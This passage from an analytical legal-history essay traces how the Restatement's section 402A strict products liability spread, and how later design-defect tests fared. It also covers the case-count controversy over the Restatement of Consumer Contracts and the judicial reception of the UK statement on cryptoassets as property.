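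Within three years, 14 other states had adopted strict liability under the section, and within ten years, by the mid-1970s, 41 had. Vetri (2009), in *Order out of Chaos*, believes that no other common-law principle has spread so widely and so fast in the United States. The European Union's predecessor followed with a strict liability directive in 1985.

Strict liability may have changed outcomes less than it changed doctrine. *Strict Products Liability and the Automobile Industry* (Whitford, 1968) examined how people resolved disputes over defective cars. The type of damage a consumer had suffered affected the pattern of settlements more than anything else. Courts had also relaxed the proof of negligence so far that manufacturers already faced "strict liability in fact". That would help explain why section 402A spread so quickly, since a judge could adopt it without greatly changing who won.

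### What the diffusion studies can measure

Canon and Baum (1981), in *Patterns of Adoption of Tort Law Innovations*, followed 23 new tort doctrines through the state courts between 1876 and 1975. They found that doctrines spread very differently from statutes, largely because a court has to wait for litigants to bring a suitable case, while a legislature can copy a neighbouring state's statute whenever it likes. Judges in a state that adopted a doctrine late may therefore have been willing to adopt it sooner.

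In *Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule*, Bird and Smythe (2012) studied how strict liability for manufacturing defects spread from 1963 to 1987. Social network analysis treats courts as linked, so that one court's decision can make a linked court more likely to follow. Bird and Smythe used it to compare how persuasive different precedents were. They also tested political and economic explanations for the spread.

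State courts tended to follow others in the same federal circuit, the region covered by one federal appeal court. This is surprising because state courts are not part of the federal system, and a state supreme court does not have to follow the decisions of neighbouring states. Illinois and Wisconsin, which adopted strict liability in 1965 and 1967, are both in the Seventh Circuit. Judges and lawyers within a circuit may read the same federal decisions and meet more often. These network effects outweighed the economic and political variables.

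State politics still had some effect. Courts were more likely to adopt the rule when one party, whichever it was, controlled both the governorship and the legislature. In an earlier version of the study, *Legal Precedents, Judicial Discretion, and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule*, Bird and Smythe note that this contradicts an economic hypothesis, which predicts that judges will be more cautious under a united government because it can overturn their rulings more easily.

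Neither study can separate the effect of the Restatement from that of the leading judgments. The ALI published section 402A for every state at once, so comparing states cannot show what would have happened without it. Comparing the years before and after publication also helps little, because *Greenman* came only a year before the ALI approved the section. The judgments and the Restatement also shared a contributor, Justice Roger Traynor, who wrote the *Greenman* judgment and advised Prosser on section 402A.

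The wording that states took from the ALI is better evidence of its influence than the rule itself, which California had already supplied. Wisconsin's supreme court expressly adopted section 402A in 1967 and two of its comments in 1975. Maine and Missouri enacted versions of the section.

### Rival histories of the same change

On the standard account, academics agreed during the 1950s that businesses should bear the cost of injuries from their products, Prosser turned that agreement into a rule, and judges adopted it. Drake similarly describes a change led from above by academics and judges, with no litigation campaign like the one civil rights lawyers ran against segregation.

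*Strict Products Liability at 50* (Graham, 2014) describes three other histories alongside this one. The "populist" history gives more credit to injured people and their lawyers. Personal injury lawyers became more numerous and better organised after the Second World War, and by the 1960s their national association ran an exchange where members could share information about recent cases and expert witnesses. Lawyers who share information can bring many similar cases without a directed campaign, so Drake may still be right that nobody directed one. Canon and Baum's finding about litigants also fits this history. By pleading Section 402A, these lawyers gave judges the chance to adopt it.

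Graham's second history covers the huge number of cases courts heard from the 1940s to the 1960s in which soft drink bottles had exploded, shattered or chipped. The victim usually had no way to find out what had gone wrong at the bottling plant. Traynor first argued for strict liability in one of these cases, in 1944. A judge who had seen several of these cases hardly needed Prosser's list to understand the problem with negligence.

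The third history covers why courts turned to tort law when they could have reformed warranty law instead. Warranty law still gave consumers narrow protection in the early 1960s, and section 402A was already dominant when warranty rules became more generous in the early 1970s. Five states widened recovery through warranty and never adopted strict liability in tort. They are the closest thing to a comparison group, though an imperfect one because their judges could also read section 402A. Their experience suggests that injured consumers would have gained better protection even without section 402A, but under rules that varied by state.

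Pushaw, who defends Priest's history, argues that slow social trends cannot explain so sudden a change, and credits the scholarly agreement of the late 1950s. This is a good argument against attributing the change to urbanisation, but it does little to separate the effect of Prosser's text from that of the judgments issued at the same time. Pushaw thinks Traynor had the greatest practical influence on the courts.

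Abraham (2009) points out that states' laws often converge over several decades anyway, and strict products liability is one of his examples. Section 402A most plausibly sped up this convergence and gave most states the same wording, but the evidence does not support crediting it with the whole change.

### The 1998 test for defective designs

Section 402A did not define "defect". It worked well for a cracked bottle, but courts struggled when a product was built as designed and the design itself was dangerous. Many courts asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weighed its risks against its usefulness. A 1996 survey cited by Vetri identified 14 tests for defective design.

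In 1998 the ALI replaced the single section with a Restatement of 21 sections on products liability. Its reporters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, kept strict liability for manufacturing defects. For design defects, section 2 requires the claimant to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Bloomberg Law's *Who's Afraid of the Restatement (Third) of Torts?* (2010) describes this as effectively a negligence standard.

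Neither test always favours the same side. Suppose a man falls out of a power boat, which circles back with nobody at the wheel and hits him. The manufacturer could argue that buyers know a boat keeps moving when nobody is steering, so the boat was no more dangerous than they expected. Under the 1998 test, the man could win by showing that a cheap switch would have stopped the engine.

The consumer test is easier for the claimant when a product behaves strangely. In one New York case, a driver swerved to avoid a deer and her sport utility vehicle rolled over. Witnesses can describe such an accident, and a jury can decide whether drivers expect it. Proving that the maker could have built a more stable vehicle takes experts and long searches through company records. Vetri says this is so expensive that only catastrophic injuries justify it. Someone injured by an AI system might face similar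 costs to prove that a safer model was feasible.

### A slower reception

Bexis, a defence lawyer who had filed briefs in the Pennsylvania litigation over section 2, surveyed its reception in September 2010. Of the 26 jurisdictions alphabetically from Alabama to Missouri, only Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Massachusetts had accepted section 2 in their highest courts. Kentucky's highest court had accepted the alternative-design requirement but left the rest undecided. Connecticut and Kansas had rejected section 2. Maryland's highest court declined to use it in a gun case, where it might have made manufacturers liable for guns that worked properly. Illinois's acceptance is not entirely clear, since Bloomberg Law reports that the state still used the consumer test in some circumstances.

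Courts have less reason to adopt a text that matches what they already do, so a count of adoptions will tend to favour a text that states a new rule over one that accurately describes an old one. This helps explain why the count for the 1998 Restatement, four out of 26 after 12 years, looks low beside 41 states in ten years. No Idaho court had discussed any part of the 1998 Restatement, yet Idaho already weighed risk against usefulness and required an alternative design. Vetri found that courts across the country accepted much the same proof in design cases, whatever test they announced.

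Wisconsin's supreme court refused to adopt the new design test in 1999 and again in 2001, in a suit by a health worker with a latex allergy against the maker of her gloves. According to Bloomberg Law, the court saw the 1998 text as at best an unnecessary departure from section 402A and at worst a political attempt to advance tort reform. By 2009 four justices, enough for a majority, wanted to adopt the new test. The court decided two suitable cases on the same day, but one of the four sat out the first case and another sat out the second, so the old rule remained.

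Two years later the Wisconsin legislature copied the 1998 test into a statute, and many lawyers assumed that the consumer test no longer applied. In 2022, in a case brought by a utility technician who was hurt when lifting tongs dropped a pole on him, the court held that the statute had preserved the consumer test because it also required the defect to make the product "unreasonably dangerous", an older phrase. Orton and Wegrzyn explain that a claimant with a design case must now satisfy both tests.

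Pennsylvania's courts are usually receptive to Restatements, but they took years to decide whether to adopt the 1998 approach. Three state supreme court justices endorsed it in 2003, one short of a majority of the full court. Two later appeals that might have settled the question ended on other grounds. In 2009 the federal appeals court for the region predicted that Pennsylvania would eventually adopt section 2, but federal trial judges continued to disagree about it. The prediction proved wrong in 2014, when the state's supreme court declined to adopt the new test in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*.

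These two states provide better evidence than the landlord cases for Balganesh's worry that an adopted section slows later change. Henderson and Twerski had to persuade judges to give up wording that the ALI had recommended and courts had applied for decades. Prosser faced no such obstacle, because few courts had a settled rule of strict liability for him to displace.

### Software left to later courts

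The 1998 Restatement left later courts to decide whether software counts as a product. Prosser had taken the opposite approach, writing a broad rule with little case law behind it. *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2025) says that courts were only starting to confront the software question. Bexis describes one court that treated an app as a product because its maker had mass-marketed it for profit.

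Leaving the question open was probably sensible in 1998. A definition written for programs sold on disks could have fitted later software badly, and if most states had adopted it, courts might now have trouble departing from it. But the omission left judges with no default rule when claims about apps and chatbots arrived. The AI project's reporters face the same choice but have less time to wait, because people are already bringing claims.

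### What the drafters of section 402A meant

Scholars still disagree about whether section 402A was meant to cover defective designs. Priest argued in 1989 that its drafters intended strict liability to apply to manufacturing defects, such as a foreign object in food, and expected negligence to govern designs and warnings. Of the 54 example cases in the section's comments, 51 concerned manufacturing defects. Corporate defence lawyers raised no serious objection to the section, which would be surprising if they had thought it exposed every design to strict liability.

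Under comment i, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Priest believed that the drafters wrote this to protect sellers of products with familiar dangers, but judges later used it as a test for condemning designs.

Michael Green, another torts scholar, replied that the section depends on how dangerous a product is, whatever the source of the danger. He argued that most of the examples concern manufacturing defects because most earlier cases did. Three of the 54 cases involved designs or warnings, so the drafters had at least come across such claims. Green also pointed out that some comments deal with products such as medicines, which can be dangerous even when perfectly made. Those comments would have been unnecessary if the section covered only manufacturing defects.

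The drafting record does not settle the argument. Page, in *Generic Product Risks*, reviewed the ALI's debate and found the comment on unavoidably unsafe products too ambiguous to help much. Abraham (2016), in *Prosser's The Fall of the Citadel*, suggests that Prosser was mainly trying to abolish the privity rule and had no full replacement in mind. Prosser may have been thinking of shoddy goods without asking why they were shoddy. Pushaw prefers Priest's reading but concedes that nobody can be certain what the drafters intended, and that they probably gave little thought to different kinds of defect. That lack of thought seems the most likely explanation, and it would account for evidence on both sides.

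Henderson and Twerski accepted Priest's history and built the 1998 Restatement around the distinction between manufacturing and design defects. Geistfeld argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* that this was a mistake. Building on Green's work, he reads section 402A as a "tort warranty", a promise implied by tort law that a product will not malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. Unlike a contractual warranty, it would protect people who bought nothing from the seller, and the seller could not disclaim it. Geistfeld's proposed test for AI safety measures depends on this reading.

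A judge can use Geistfeld's test without resolving the history. In a state that adopted section 402A, the courts' later decisions are the binding law, even those Prosser may never have expected. Geistfeld's account of 1964 could persuade a court to reconsider those decisions, but a state supreme court that has applied the section to designs for 50 years has little reason to stop just because the drafters had bottles in mind when they wrote it.

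## What happened when researchers rechecked the cases behind a Restatement

Priest checked Prosser's 40 cases two decades after the ALI published section 402A. Critics rechecked the cases behind the ALI's Restatement of consumer contract law before the members voted on it. That Restatement covers the standard terms people accept, usually without reading them, when they buy a phone or open an online account.

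### Counting decisions to find the rule

In 2012 the American Law Institute (ALI) chose three law professors, Oren Bar-Gill, Omri Ben-Shahar and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, as reporters to draft its Restatement of Consumer Contracts. Reporters normally read the decisions of the states' highest courts and pick out the leading ones. The three professors thought this too subjective for a field in which the law was still changing, as they explain in *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2025). They set out to collect every state and federal court decision on each disputed question, including unpublished ones.

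The reporters began with a broad database search, removed the cases that looked irrelevant, and followed citations to find more. They coded each decision, recording its facts, its outcome and above all the court's reasoning. Finally, they counted how often courts in other states had cited or followed it, much as Dear and Jessen had done to rank state courts. Using such a measure to find the majority rule was new for an ALI reporter. The draft contained six studies of this kind.

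The Restatement's reporters studied whether courts treat a company's online privacy policy as a contract. If it is one, a customer can sue when the company breaks a promise in the policy, such as a promise not to sell her data. Textbooks relied on a 2004 decision that Northwest Airlines' policy was not a contract. The reporters found 51 decisions from 2004 to 2015. By their coding, courts recognised the policy as a contract in 35 and refused to in five, while the other 11 were decided on other grounds. The reporters concluded that courts were seven times more likely to treat a privacy policy as a contract than not, and wrote a comment applying contract law to agreements about privacy.

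This method has the advantage of being easier to criticise than Prosser's. Other people can test a published ratio, whereas a reporter who picks 40 cases by hand can always say that those are the ones that matter.

### Fifteen decisions out of 51

Klass, a Georgetown law professor, tested the ratio in *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law* (2019). The reporters gave him a partly coded list of their 51 decisions. He found that only 15 addressed the question, even under criteria he considered generous. Eleven of those supported the reporters and four did not, a ratio of less than three to one.

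In many of the other decisions, a company used its privacy policy as a defence. Suppose a woman sues her email provider under a privacy statute for scanning her messages, and the provider replies that she consented by accepting its policy. The reporters coded such cases as recognising the policy as a contract. Klass objected that the courts had applied rules on consent from tort law and statutes. He was right to separate consent from contract, since a patient who agrees to an operation has consented to it whether or not she has made a contract.

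Klass also found less of a trend than the reporters had. Most of the movement towards treating policies as contracts came before 2010, and the ratio then fell slightly. The reporters' leading case, about the airline JetBlue, was cited often, but mostly on other points. In *Final Thoughts on the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, he added that the JetBlue court seemed to require customers to prove they had relied on the policy, which the draft's own rules did not.

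Klass's smaller sample also makes his result less certain. The reporters' count was 35 out of 40 (88 per cent), and Klass's was 11 out of 15 (73 per cent). If these decisions were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be roughly 74 to 95 per cent for the reporters' count and 48 to 89 per cent for Klass's, so his figures are just compatible with courts being evenly split. Court decisions are not a random sample, so the intervals are only a rough guide, but they are relevant because lawyers read a Restatement partly to predict what the next judge will do. Most of the 51 decisions are also weak evidence for that purpose, because the vast majority came from federal trial courts and about two-thirds ruled only on whether a claim could go ahead.

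### False positives and missed cases

Adam Levitin and seven other ALI members, all involved in the project as advisers or in its members' group, reread the privacy cases and agreed with Klass. They then reviewed the two largest datasets, one on businesses that change their terms after the sale and the other on clickwrap, where a customer clicks "I agree" to terms on a screen. Levitin, Kim and colleagues report in *The Replication Crisis of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts* that they read 186 cases without looking at the reporters' coding.

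In *ALI Consumer Contracts Restatement* (2019), a post on the blog Credit Slips, Levitin called a case a "false positive" if the reporters had counted it as relevant when it wasn't. The group included disputes between two businesses, decisions that a higher court had overturned, duplicates, credit card cases that depended on a statute, and cases in which nobody had clicked on anything. Fisher's *'This doesn't help'* reports that, by this definition, 63 per cent of the cases on changed terms and nearly half of the clickwrap cases were false positives. In 11 per cent of the remaining clickwrap cases, the court had not enforced the term.

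These percentages combine plain mistakes, such as counting an overturned decision or counting the same decision twice, with disagreements about method. The value of credit card cases is debatable, for example, because a judge applying a statute may still say something about how much notice a customer should get. The eight were also critics of the draft. Reading the cases blind kept them from being swayed by the reporters' coding, but not by their own views about which cases should count.

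Removing irrelevant cases from a sample may not change the balance of outcomes much, but missing cases could do more damage if most of them go one way. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, looked for missing cases in the study of terms that arrive after payment. Credit Slips reported his preliminary finding that the reporters had missed a number of state supreme court decisions, many of which went against the reporters' position.

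The critics also objected that the reporters relied on only 20 state court decisions, from 13 states. Contract law is mostly state law, and a federal judge who applies it must predict how that state's courts would rule. Bar-Gill and colleagues answer that most of the new law began in federal courts, and that state supreme courts reached the same conclusions years later. That is a good reason to include federal decisions, but a weaker reason to count each one as if it settled state law. In Pennsylvania, for example, a federal appeals court predicted that the state supreme court would adopt the 1998 design test, but the state court declined to do so.

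### Two cases in the wrong column

One coding error involved *Schnabel v. Trilegiant* (2012), in which the company emailed customers an arbitration clause after their purchase. The court held that the clause did not bind them because they had never agreed to it. The draft nevertheless listed the case as support for "pay now, terms later" contracts, as the New York Attorney General (2019) pointed out in a letter to ALI members. The reporters may have included it because the judges accepted that later terms could bind a customer in other circumstances. But a lawyer who trusted the list might have told a client that it could email its terms after the sale, as Trilegiant did.

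Steven Weise, a commercial lawyer on the ALI's Council, found a similar problem in the critics' count. They had counted *Cullinane v. Uber* (2018) as a refusal to enforce clickwrap terms. Weise replied on The ALI Adviser that the court accepted that customers can make a contract by clicking, but ruled against Uber because its notice was inadequate.

The two sides classified the cases differently because they were asking different questions. The critics asked whether the court had enforced the terms, while Weise thought the right question was whether it would have enforced them if the business had done everything properly. Almost any decision supports the draft on Weise's question, since only a ruling that no online contract can ever bind a consumer would count against it. His version of the rule is therefore very likely to be correct, but it doesn't much help a company that wants to know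 how large its notice has to be.

### The reporters' reply

Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler replied in *Reporters’ Statement Concerning Research Methods* that they had drawn the rules from long-standing doctrine and leading decisions in the traditional way, and that the counts were a secondary "safety check". They also argued that the critics' findings confirmed the rules. Klass found that courts enforced privacy policies in 11 of 15 cases, and Levitin's group found that they enforced clickwrap terms in 89 per cent of relevant cases. The reporters said that in the remaining clickwrap cases the business had not met the draft's conditions.

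The reporters also defended their choice of cases. They thought Klass had wrongly ignored obiter dicta, remarks a judge makes that aren't needed to decide the case. The common law develops partly through such remarks, and the reporters noted that Klass's own casebook is full of them. They thought credit card cases belonged in the count because the principles of contract law are the same whatever the contract is about. They admitted to some "minor and inconsequential errors", such as counting one case twice.

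Klass answered that his coding had not separated dicta from holdings. He accepted that dicta can be evidence of the law, but thought a passing remark in a trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss was much weaker evidence than one from a respected appeals court.

The "safety check" defence is hard to accept. Levitin and colleagues say that the reporters did not claim to have also used the traditional method until they had seen the critics' findings. In 2017 the reporters had written that they based the black letter on the counts and added qualitative support.

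The reporters' argument about which way the cases lean is much stronger. Neither recheck found a majority against the draft, and Berman (2020), who examined the consumer advocates' criticisms, also concluded that the reporters had read the trend correctly. In 2025 the reporters wrote that a ratio of 7:1 or 4:1 should make no difference to the rule. Klass's ratio was 11 to 4. Their point still holds for a reader who only wants to know which side has more cases, but it holds less well for a judge in a state with no precedent. She might treat the question as closed if she were told that courts agree by seven to one and that the trend is growing. If she knew that the support came to 11 decisions, mostly by trial courts, she would have good reason to think it through herself.

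The two sides also disagree about how open the research was. Bar-Gill and colleagues say their data were freely available from the start of collection. Klass wrote in 2019 that they had published neither the data nor their search and coding methods. In 2017 the reporters promised to release their databases once the Restatement was published, which fits Klass's account better.

### Opposition from both sides

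In a letter dated 14 May 2019, the New York Attorney General urged ALI members, on behalf of 23 state attorneys general, to reject the draft, objecting that section 2 would bind consumers to terms they had never really agreed to, as long as the business gave the barest notice. The draft offered consumers protection against unconscionable (grossly unfair) terms, but few can afford to go to court to use it.

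The attorneys general also objected to "salience", the reporters' idea that courts need to worry less about terms that influence many consumers' buying decisions, such as price, because competition will keep those terms fair. They said no court had ever applied it. This was a more serious problem for a Restatement than an inaccurate count of cases, because the reporters had drawn the idea from their own academic work and no recount could have shown it to be existing law.

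Business groups also attacked the draft, because they thought it strengthened consumers' defences and would cause more litigation. A group of corporate general counsels wanted the ALI to abandon it. In *The American Law Institute's Unsound Bid to Reinvent Contract Law*, Appel objected to the attempt to create a separate law of consumer contracts. Companies particularly disliked the comment on privacy policies, which could have made class actions easier. Opposition from both sides doesn't show that the draft reported the cases accurately, because the two sides were mostly arguing about whether the rules were good.

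### What the members approved

The members met on 21 May 2019. After a heated debate, they had approved only section 1, on definitions, when the session ended. *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (McCoy, 2025) describes what followed. McCoy was an adviser to the project and one of the eight who had rechecked the cases, so the paper is partly an insider's account of her own side's campaign.

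The next draft did not appear until October 2021. Weise acted as an intermediary between the reporters and the members, and in May 2022 the members approved a revised text, on the understanding that the reporters would make further changes. The main changes of 2022, some made before the vote and some after it, helped consumers:

- A business must prove that the consumer agreed and had reasonable notice of the terms.
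- Courts should read unclear terms against the business and in line with what consumers reasonably expect.
- Whether notice was reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including the individual consumer's dealings with the business.
- Consumers can challenge any term as procedurally unconscionable, meaning unfair in the way the business introduced it, where an earlier draft had covered only standard terms.

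Section 2 kept the central rule that standard terms bind a consumer who had reasonable notice of them and a chance to read them, including when the business supplies them after the sale and the consumer does not cancel. Salience remained in the comments and notes but not in the black letter. McCoy thinks the result did not please industry, consumer groups or the reporters. The ALI published the Restatement in 2024, and the reporters say that courts, including some state supreme courts, have begun to rely on it.

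These changes are compromises about how much protection consumers should have, and none of them corrects a case count. The members never voted on whether Klass or the reporters had read the privacy cases correctly. The ALI has approved rules that the reporters once said they had based on the counts, but it takes no responsibility for the counts themselves, because they were published in the reporters' notes.

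The recheck may have had more effect on the privacy comment. Klass sent the reporters an early version of his article in June 2017. That December they rewrote the comment so that contract law applied to a privacy policy only "if" the business had presented it in a way that made it a contract. By September 2018 the comment stated that it did not attempt to decide which privacy terms were contracts. The ALI Adviser presents these edits as responses to critical comments in general, so it is unclear how much Klass influenced them. The new wording is safer, but supporting it did not require a study of 51 decisions.

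### Checking a text against a statute

Counting decisions is less useful when most of the law is in a statute. The ALI has also been working on a Restatement of US copyright law, which rests mostly on a federal statute. In 2026, advisers to that project resigned, claiming it misstates the law, and Senators Thom Tillis and Adam Schiff asked the ALI 14 questions about it.

A reader can test part of such a claim by comparing the ALI's wording with the Act's. If the two conflict, the number of judges who have cited the section does not matter. The test works less well where Congress used broad words and left the details to judges, as it did with fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. There the argument is again about which decisions count and how to read them.

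### Checking an analogy

There are hardly any AI decisions to recheck. If the ALI's AI reporters write that a trained model is a product because an expert can test it like a ladder, nobody will find an overturned AI judgment in their notes. If a critic objects that providers keep altering their models, the reporters can answer that an expert could test each version. Neither side has misread a case, so researchers would have no error rate to publish, and a judge would have to decide which argument is more persuasive.

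A critic can still read the older cases to check whether courts judged ladders and car frames the way the reporters describe. It would be just as useful to look for omitted cases, as Widen did, such as decisions that treated something as a service even though an expert could have tested it. A new case may resemble two older ones, and if the drafter mentions only one, readers can't see that the drafter made a choice.

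Outside critics of the AI project cannot see its drafts, so they have less to work with than the critics of the consumer contracts draft did. Levitin's group could read the consumer contracts drafts because they were taking part in that project, and Klass had a list of cases from the reporters. Klass still doubted that the ALI's closed process was suited to large studies of case law. It is no better suited to testing analogies, since the people most likely to spot a bad one may be engineers who are not ALI members.

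A later recount of AI decisions would have a different weakness. If courts follow the ALI on AI, their decisions will look like evidence that its text described the law correctly from the start. Public Citizen's *Critique of the ALI's draft Restatement of the Law of Consumer Contracts* argued that the ALI's text would strongly influence later decisions because there were few relevant cases and courts had reached no consensus. Section 402A shows how such influence can mislead a later count. Few of Prosser's cases clearly supported the rule when he listed them, but anyone who had counted the states ten years later would have found it well established.

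## How earlier expert statements on technology fared

William Prosser wrote section 402A for products that courts already knew, such as lathes and soft drink bottles. Later groups of experts tried to state the law for technology that judges had rarely dealt with, and four of their texts are old enough for us to assess how they were received. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a statement on cryptoassets in 2019, and an English judge relied on it within a month. American judges began citing the Sedona Principles, which deal with electronic evidence, while they were still a draft. Governments have accepted the Tallinn Manuals on cyber operations between states only in part. The principles on software contracts that the ALI approved in 2009 seem to have had little effect in court.

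### Whether a bitcoin can be property

A cryptoasset such as a bitcoin exists only as entries in a shared digital ledger. Whoever knows a secret number, the private key, can transfer the asset. If an exchange goes bankrupt, a customer who owns the bitcoin it holds for her can take it out before the exchange pays its creditors, while a customer who only has a claim against the exchange must wait with the other creditors. Ownership also lets a theft victim make a claim against people with whom she has no contract.

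The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* (2019) identified no authoritative decision in any common law country on whether cryptoassets are property. A few judges had treated cryptocurrency as property, but only in cases where nobody argued the opposite. In *B2C2 v Quoine* (2019), the Singapore case it cited for support, the exchange had conceded the point. There was much more law on other unusual kinds of property, such as milk quotas and carbon emissions allowances, which English courts had already accepted.

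The *Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts* started from *National Provincial Bank v Ainsworth* (1965), in which Lord Wilberforce said that property must be definable, that other people must be able to identify it and take it over, and that it must have some permanence. A bitcoin's public data defines and identifies it, and the holder of the private key can transfer it and keep everyone else out. The ledger is not perfectly stable, since users can disagree and split it in two, but ordinary assets also decay or disappear. The statement concluded that cryptoassets had every characteristic of property, and that the law would treat them as property unless it had some special reason not to.

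English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property, partly because two people can know the same thing at once. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2019 Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts considered whether this prevented bitcoin from being property. It answered that a private key is valuable for what it allows the holder to do, and that the ledger prevents anyone from spending the same bitcoin twice.

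The harder objection came from a remark by Lord Justice Fry in *Colonial Bank v Whinney* (1885). Fry said that personal property is either a thing in possession, such as a painting, or a thing in action, such as a debt, and that there is no third kind. A bitcoin is intangible, and nobody owes its holder anything, so it seems to be neither. The drafters pointed out that the case was about whether shares were things in action under a bankruptcy statute. Everyone agreed that the shares were property, so Fry did not need to decide the limits of what counts as property.

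This is a persuasive reading of Fry. But in 2014 the Court of Appeal had used the same remark to reject an argument about a database, finding it "very difficult to accept" that intangible property, patents aside, went beyond things in action. So in 2019 a cautious lawyer could fairly have told a client that the question was open.

The statement took a bolder position on stolen coins. If a thief sells Alice's painting to Bob, Alice still owns it. The drafters thought a stolen bitcoin was different, because a transfer cancels the old coin and creates a new one, which belongs to Bob. The first two judgments to use the statement did not depend on this claim, so the judges' approval does not cover it.

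The taskforce received over 140 written responses to its consultation. It also sought advice from 29 specialists, including the Bank of England, the Treasury and the London Stock Exchange, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What is the legal status of cryptoassets and smart contracts?* (2019). Sir Geoffrey Vos wrote in the foreword to the taskforce's statement that it was not his role as a judge to endorse the contents.

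### How much the judges borrowed

An insurer was the first to use the statement. In October 2019 a hacker encrypted a Canadian company's computers and demanded a ransom. The company's English insurer paid $950,000 in bitcoin, then traced 96 of the 109.25 bitcoins to an address linked to the Bitfinex exchange. It asked the High Court for a proprietary injunction, an order that stops people from disposing of property the claimant says it owns.

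Mr Justice Bryan granted the order in *AA v Persons Unknown* on 13 December 2019, 25 days after the taskforce published its statement. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's official summary, *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), he found that bitcoins met Lord Wilberforce's criteria, as the taskforce and the Singapore court had concluded. He also adopted the taskforce's reasoning on Fry's remark. SCL's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020) quotes him as calling the taskforce's analysis "compelling" and saying that the court should adopt it "for the reasons identified therein".

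The judge, Bryan, borrowed almost all of his reasoning on the hardest point. The circumstances made this easy, because the insurer had to show only that there was a serious issue to be tried and nobody argued against it. The court sat in private, without notice to the other side, so that the hackers would not move the bitcoins. Bryan limited his conclusion to what an interim order required.

Some of the early praise came from people close to the project. *Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts receives first judicial approval*, by David Quest and Jones, called the statement a landmark, but Quest had helped to write it. The two barristers who wrote for SCL belonged to the same chambers as another drafter, Matthew Lavy, though they warned readers that the case was not a defended claim.

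New Zealand's High Court gave the argument a better test in *Ruscoe v Cryptopia* (2020), where both sides had lawyers and a lot of money was at stake. Hackers had stolen about NZ$30 million in cryptocurrency from the Cryptopia exchange, which was in liquidation. If the account holders owned the remaining coins, the other creditors would recover less than half of what they claimed. If everyone shared equally, the creditors' barrister estimated that each would recover over 85 per cent.

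The judge decided that the coins were property and that Cryptopia held them on trust for the account holders. He discussed the property question in 84 paragraphs of the judgment. Five of these quote or cite the taskforce's statement in support, two of them with long extracts. The judge also rejected the same two objections that the taskforce had addressed.

But much of the judge's reasoning came from other sources. The judge worked through Lord Wilberforce's criteria, comparing the records of a cryptocurrency with numbered bank accounts. The account holders' barrister had supplied detailed arguments, and New Zealand's courts had already treated private emails and a digital copy of security footage as property. The ruling also depended on the very wide definition of property in New Zealand's Companies Act. Beyond that definition, the judge said only that cryptocurrencies were "probably" property.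 Solinas (2021), in *Investors’ Rights in (Crypto) Custodial Holdings*, considers that the court relied on the statement "to a significant extent". That is a fair description of how the judge framed the question, but less so of the detailed reasons.

The New Zealand judge also noticed that only the insurer's lawyers had appeared in *AA* and that Bryan had relied mainly on the statement. This matters because the later authorities relied on the earlier ones. The drafters cited *B2C2*, Bryan cited *B2C2* and the drafters, and the New Zealand judge cited all three. By mid-2020 a lawyer could list four authorities for treating cryptocurrency as property, but a court had heard both sides of that question in only one of them.

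### From a statement to an Act

English judges soon needed the statement less because they could cite earlier cases. In September 2024 a deputy High Court judge held in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* that Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, was property. According to *Tracing things crypto as property* (Castle and Yang, 2024), the judge found a strong line of authority and cited *AA* and *Tulip Trading*, a 2023 Court of Appeal case mainly about whether bitcoin's developers owe duties to its owners. *AA*, an interim ruling from a one-sided hearing, had become a leading authority. A count of citations to the statement would miss judges who follow *AA* instead.

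Parliament then dealt with Fry's remark directly. Under section 1 of the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be property even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. Yang (2025), in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act*, notes that no earlier legislation had recognised a third category. The Act leaves the courts to decide what belongs in it. Six years after the taskforce had answered the question, the Law Commission still thought the answer needed the support of a statute. As quoted in Hill Dickinson's *Property (Digital Assets) Act 2025*, it explained that the Act follows the direction of recent cases but removes "the lingering uncertainty" left by the lack of a definitive ruling from a higher court.

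The new category is already reaching beyond cryptocurrency. In early 2026 the Court of Appeal held that gold pieces in the online game RuneScape are property that can be stolen. Vora (2026), in *Three Months On*, reports that the court confined its conclusion to criminal law but remarked that the gold pieces met all of Lord Wilberforce's criteria.

Litigants now argue about remedies rather than whether bitcoin is property. In the High Court's *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* (2026), a man accused his estranged wife of secretly recording the 24 words that gave access to bitcoin worth at least £160 million, then taking it. Her barrister conceded that bitcoin is property. The dispute was over conversion, the tort of treating someone else's goods as one's own. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords had refused to extend conversion to contractual rights, and the judge concluded that this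 also ruled it out for bitcoin. Reed Smith's *English High Court rules on limits of tort law* notes that courts in the United States, Canada and New Zealand have already extended conversion to digital or other intangible property.

The taskforce correctly predicted this result in 2019, when it wrote that conversion was available only for tangible property. The claimant must now rely on other claims, such as unjust enrichment.

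The judge in that case admitted that "bitcoin storage is not a familiar area to me". Nine days after the judgment, the taskforce published technical guidance for courts on how people control digital assets in practice, according to DLA Piper's *Conversion and cryptoassets* (2026). Judges evidently still want help with the technology, even where the taskforce's answer on the law is generally accepted.

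### A warranty that software companies opposed

When the American Law Institute (ALI) began its software project, American courts had been deciding software disputes for decades, often by applying state statutes on the sale of goods even though software was not clearly a good. The body that drafts model laws for the American states had approved a special statute, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), in 1999, but only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, and several states passed laws to shield their residents from it. *A first look at the proposed Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, by Cem Kaner, a software engineer and lawyer who attended the ALI's meeting, described the new principles as a replacement for UCITA.

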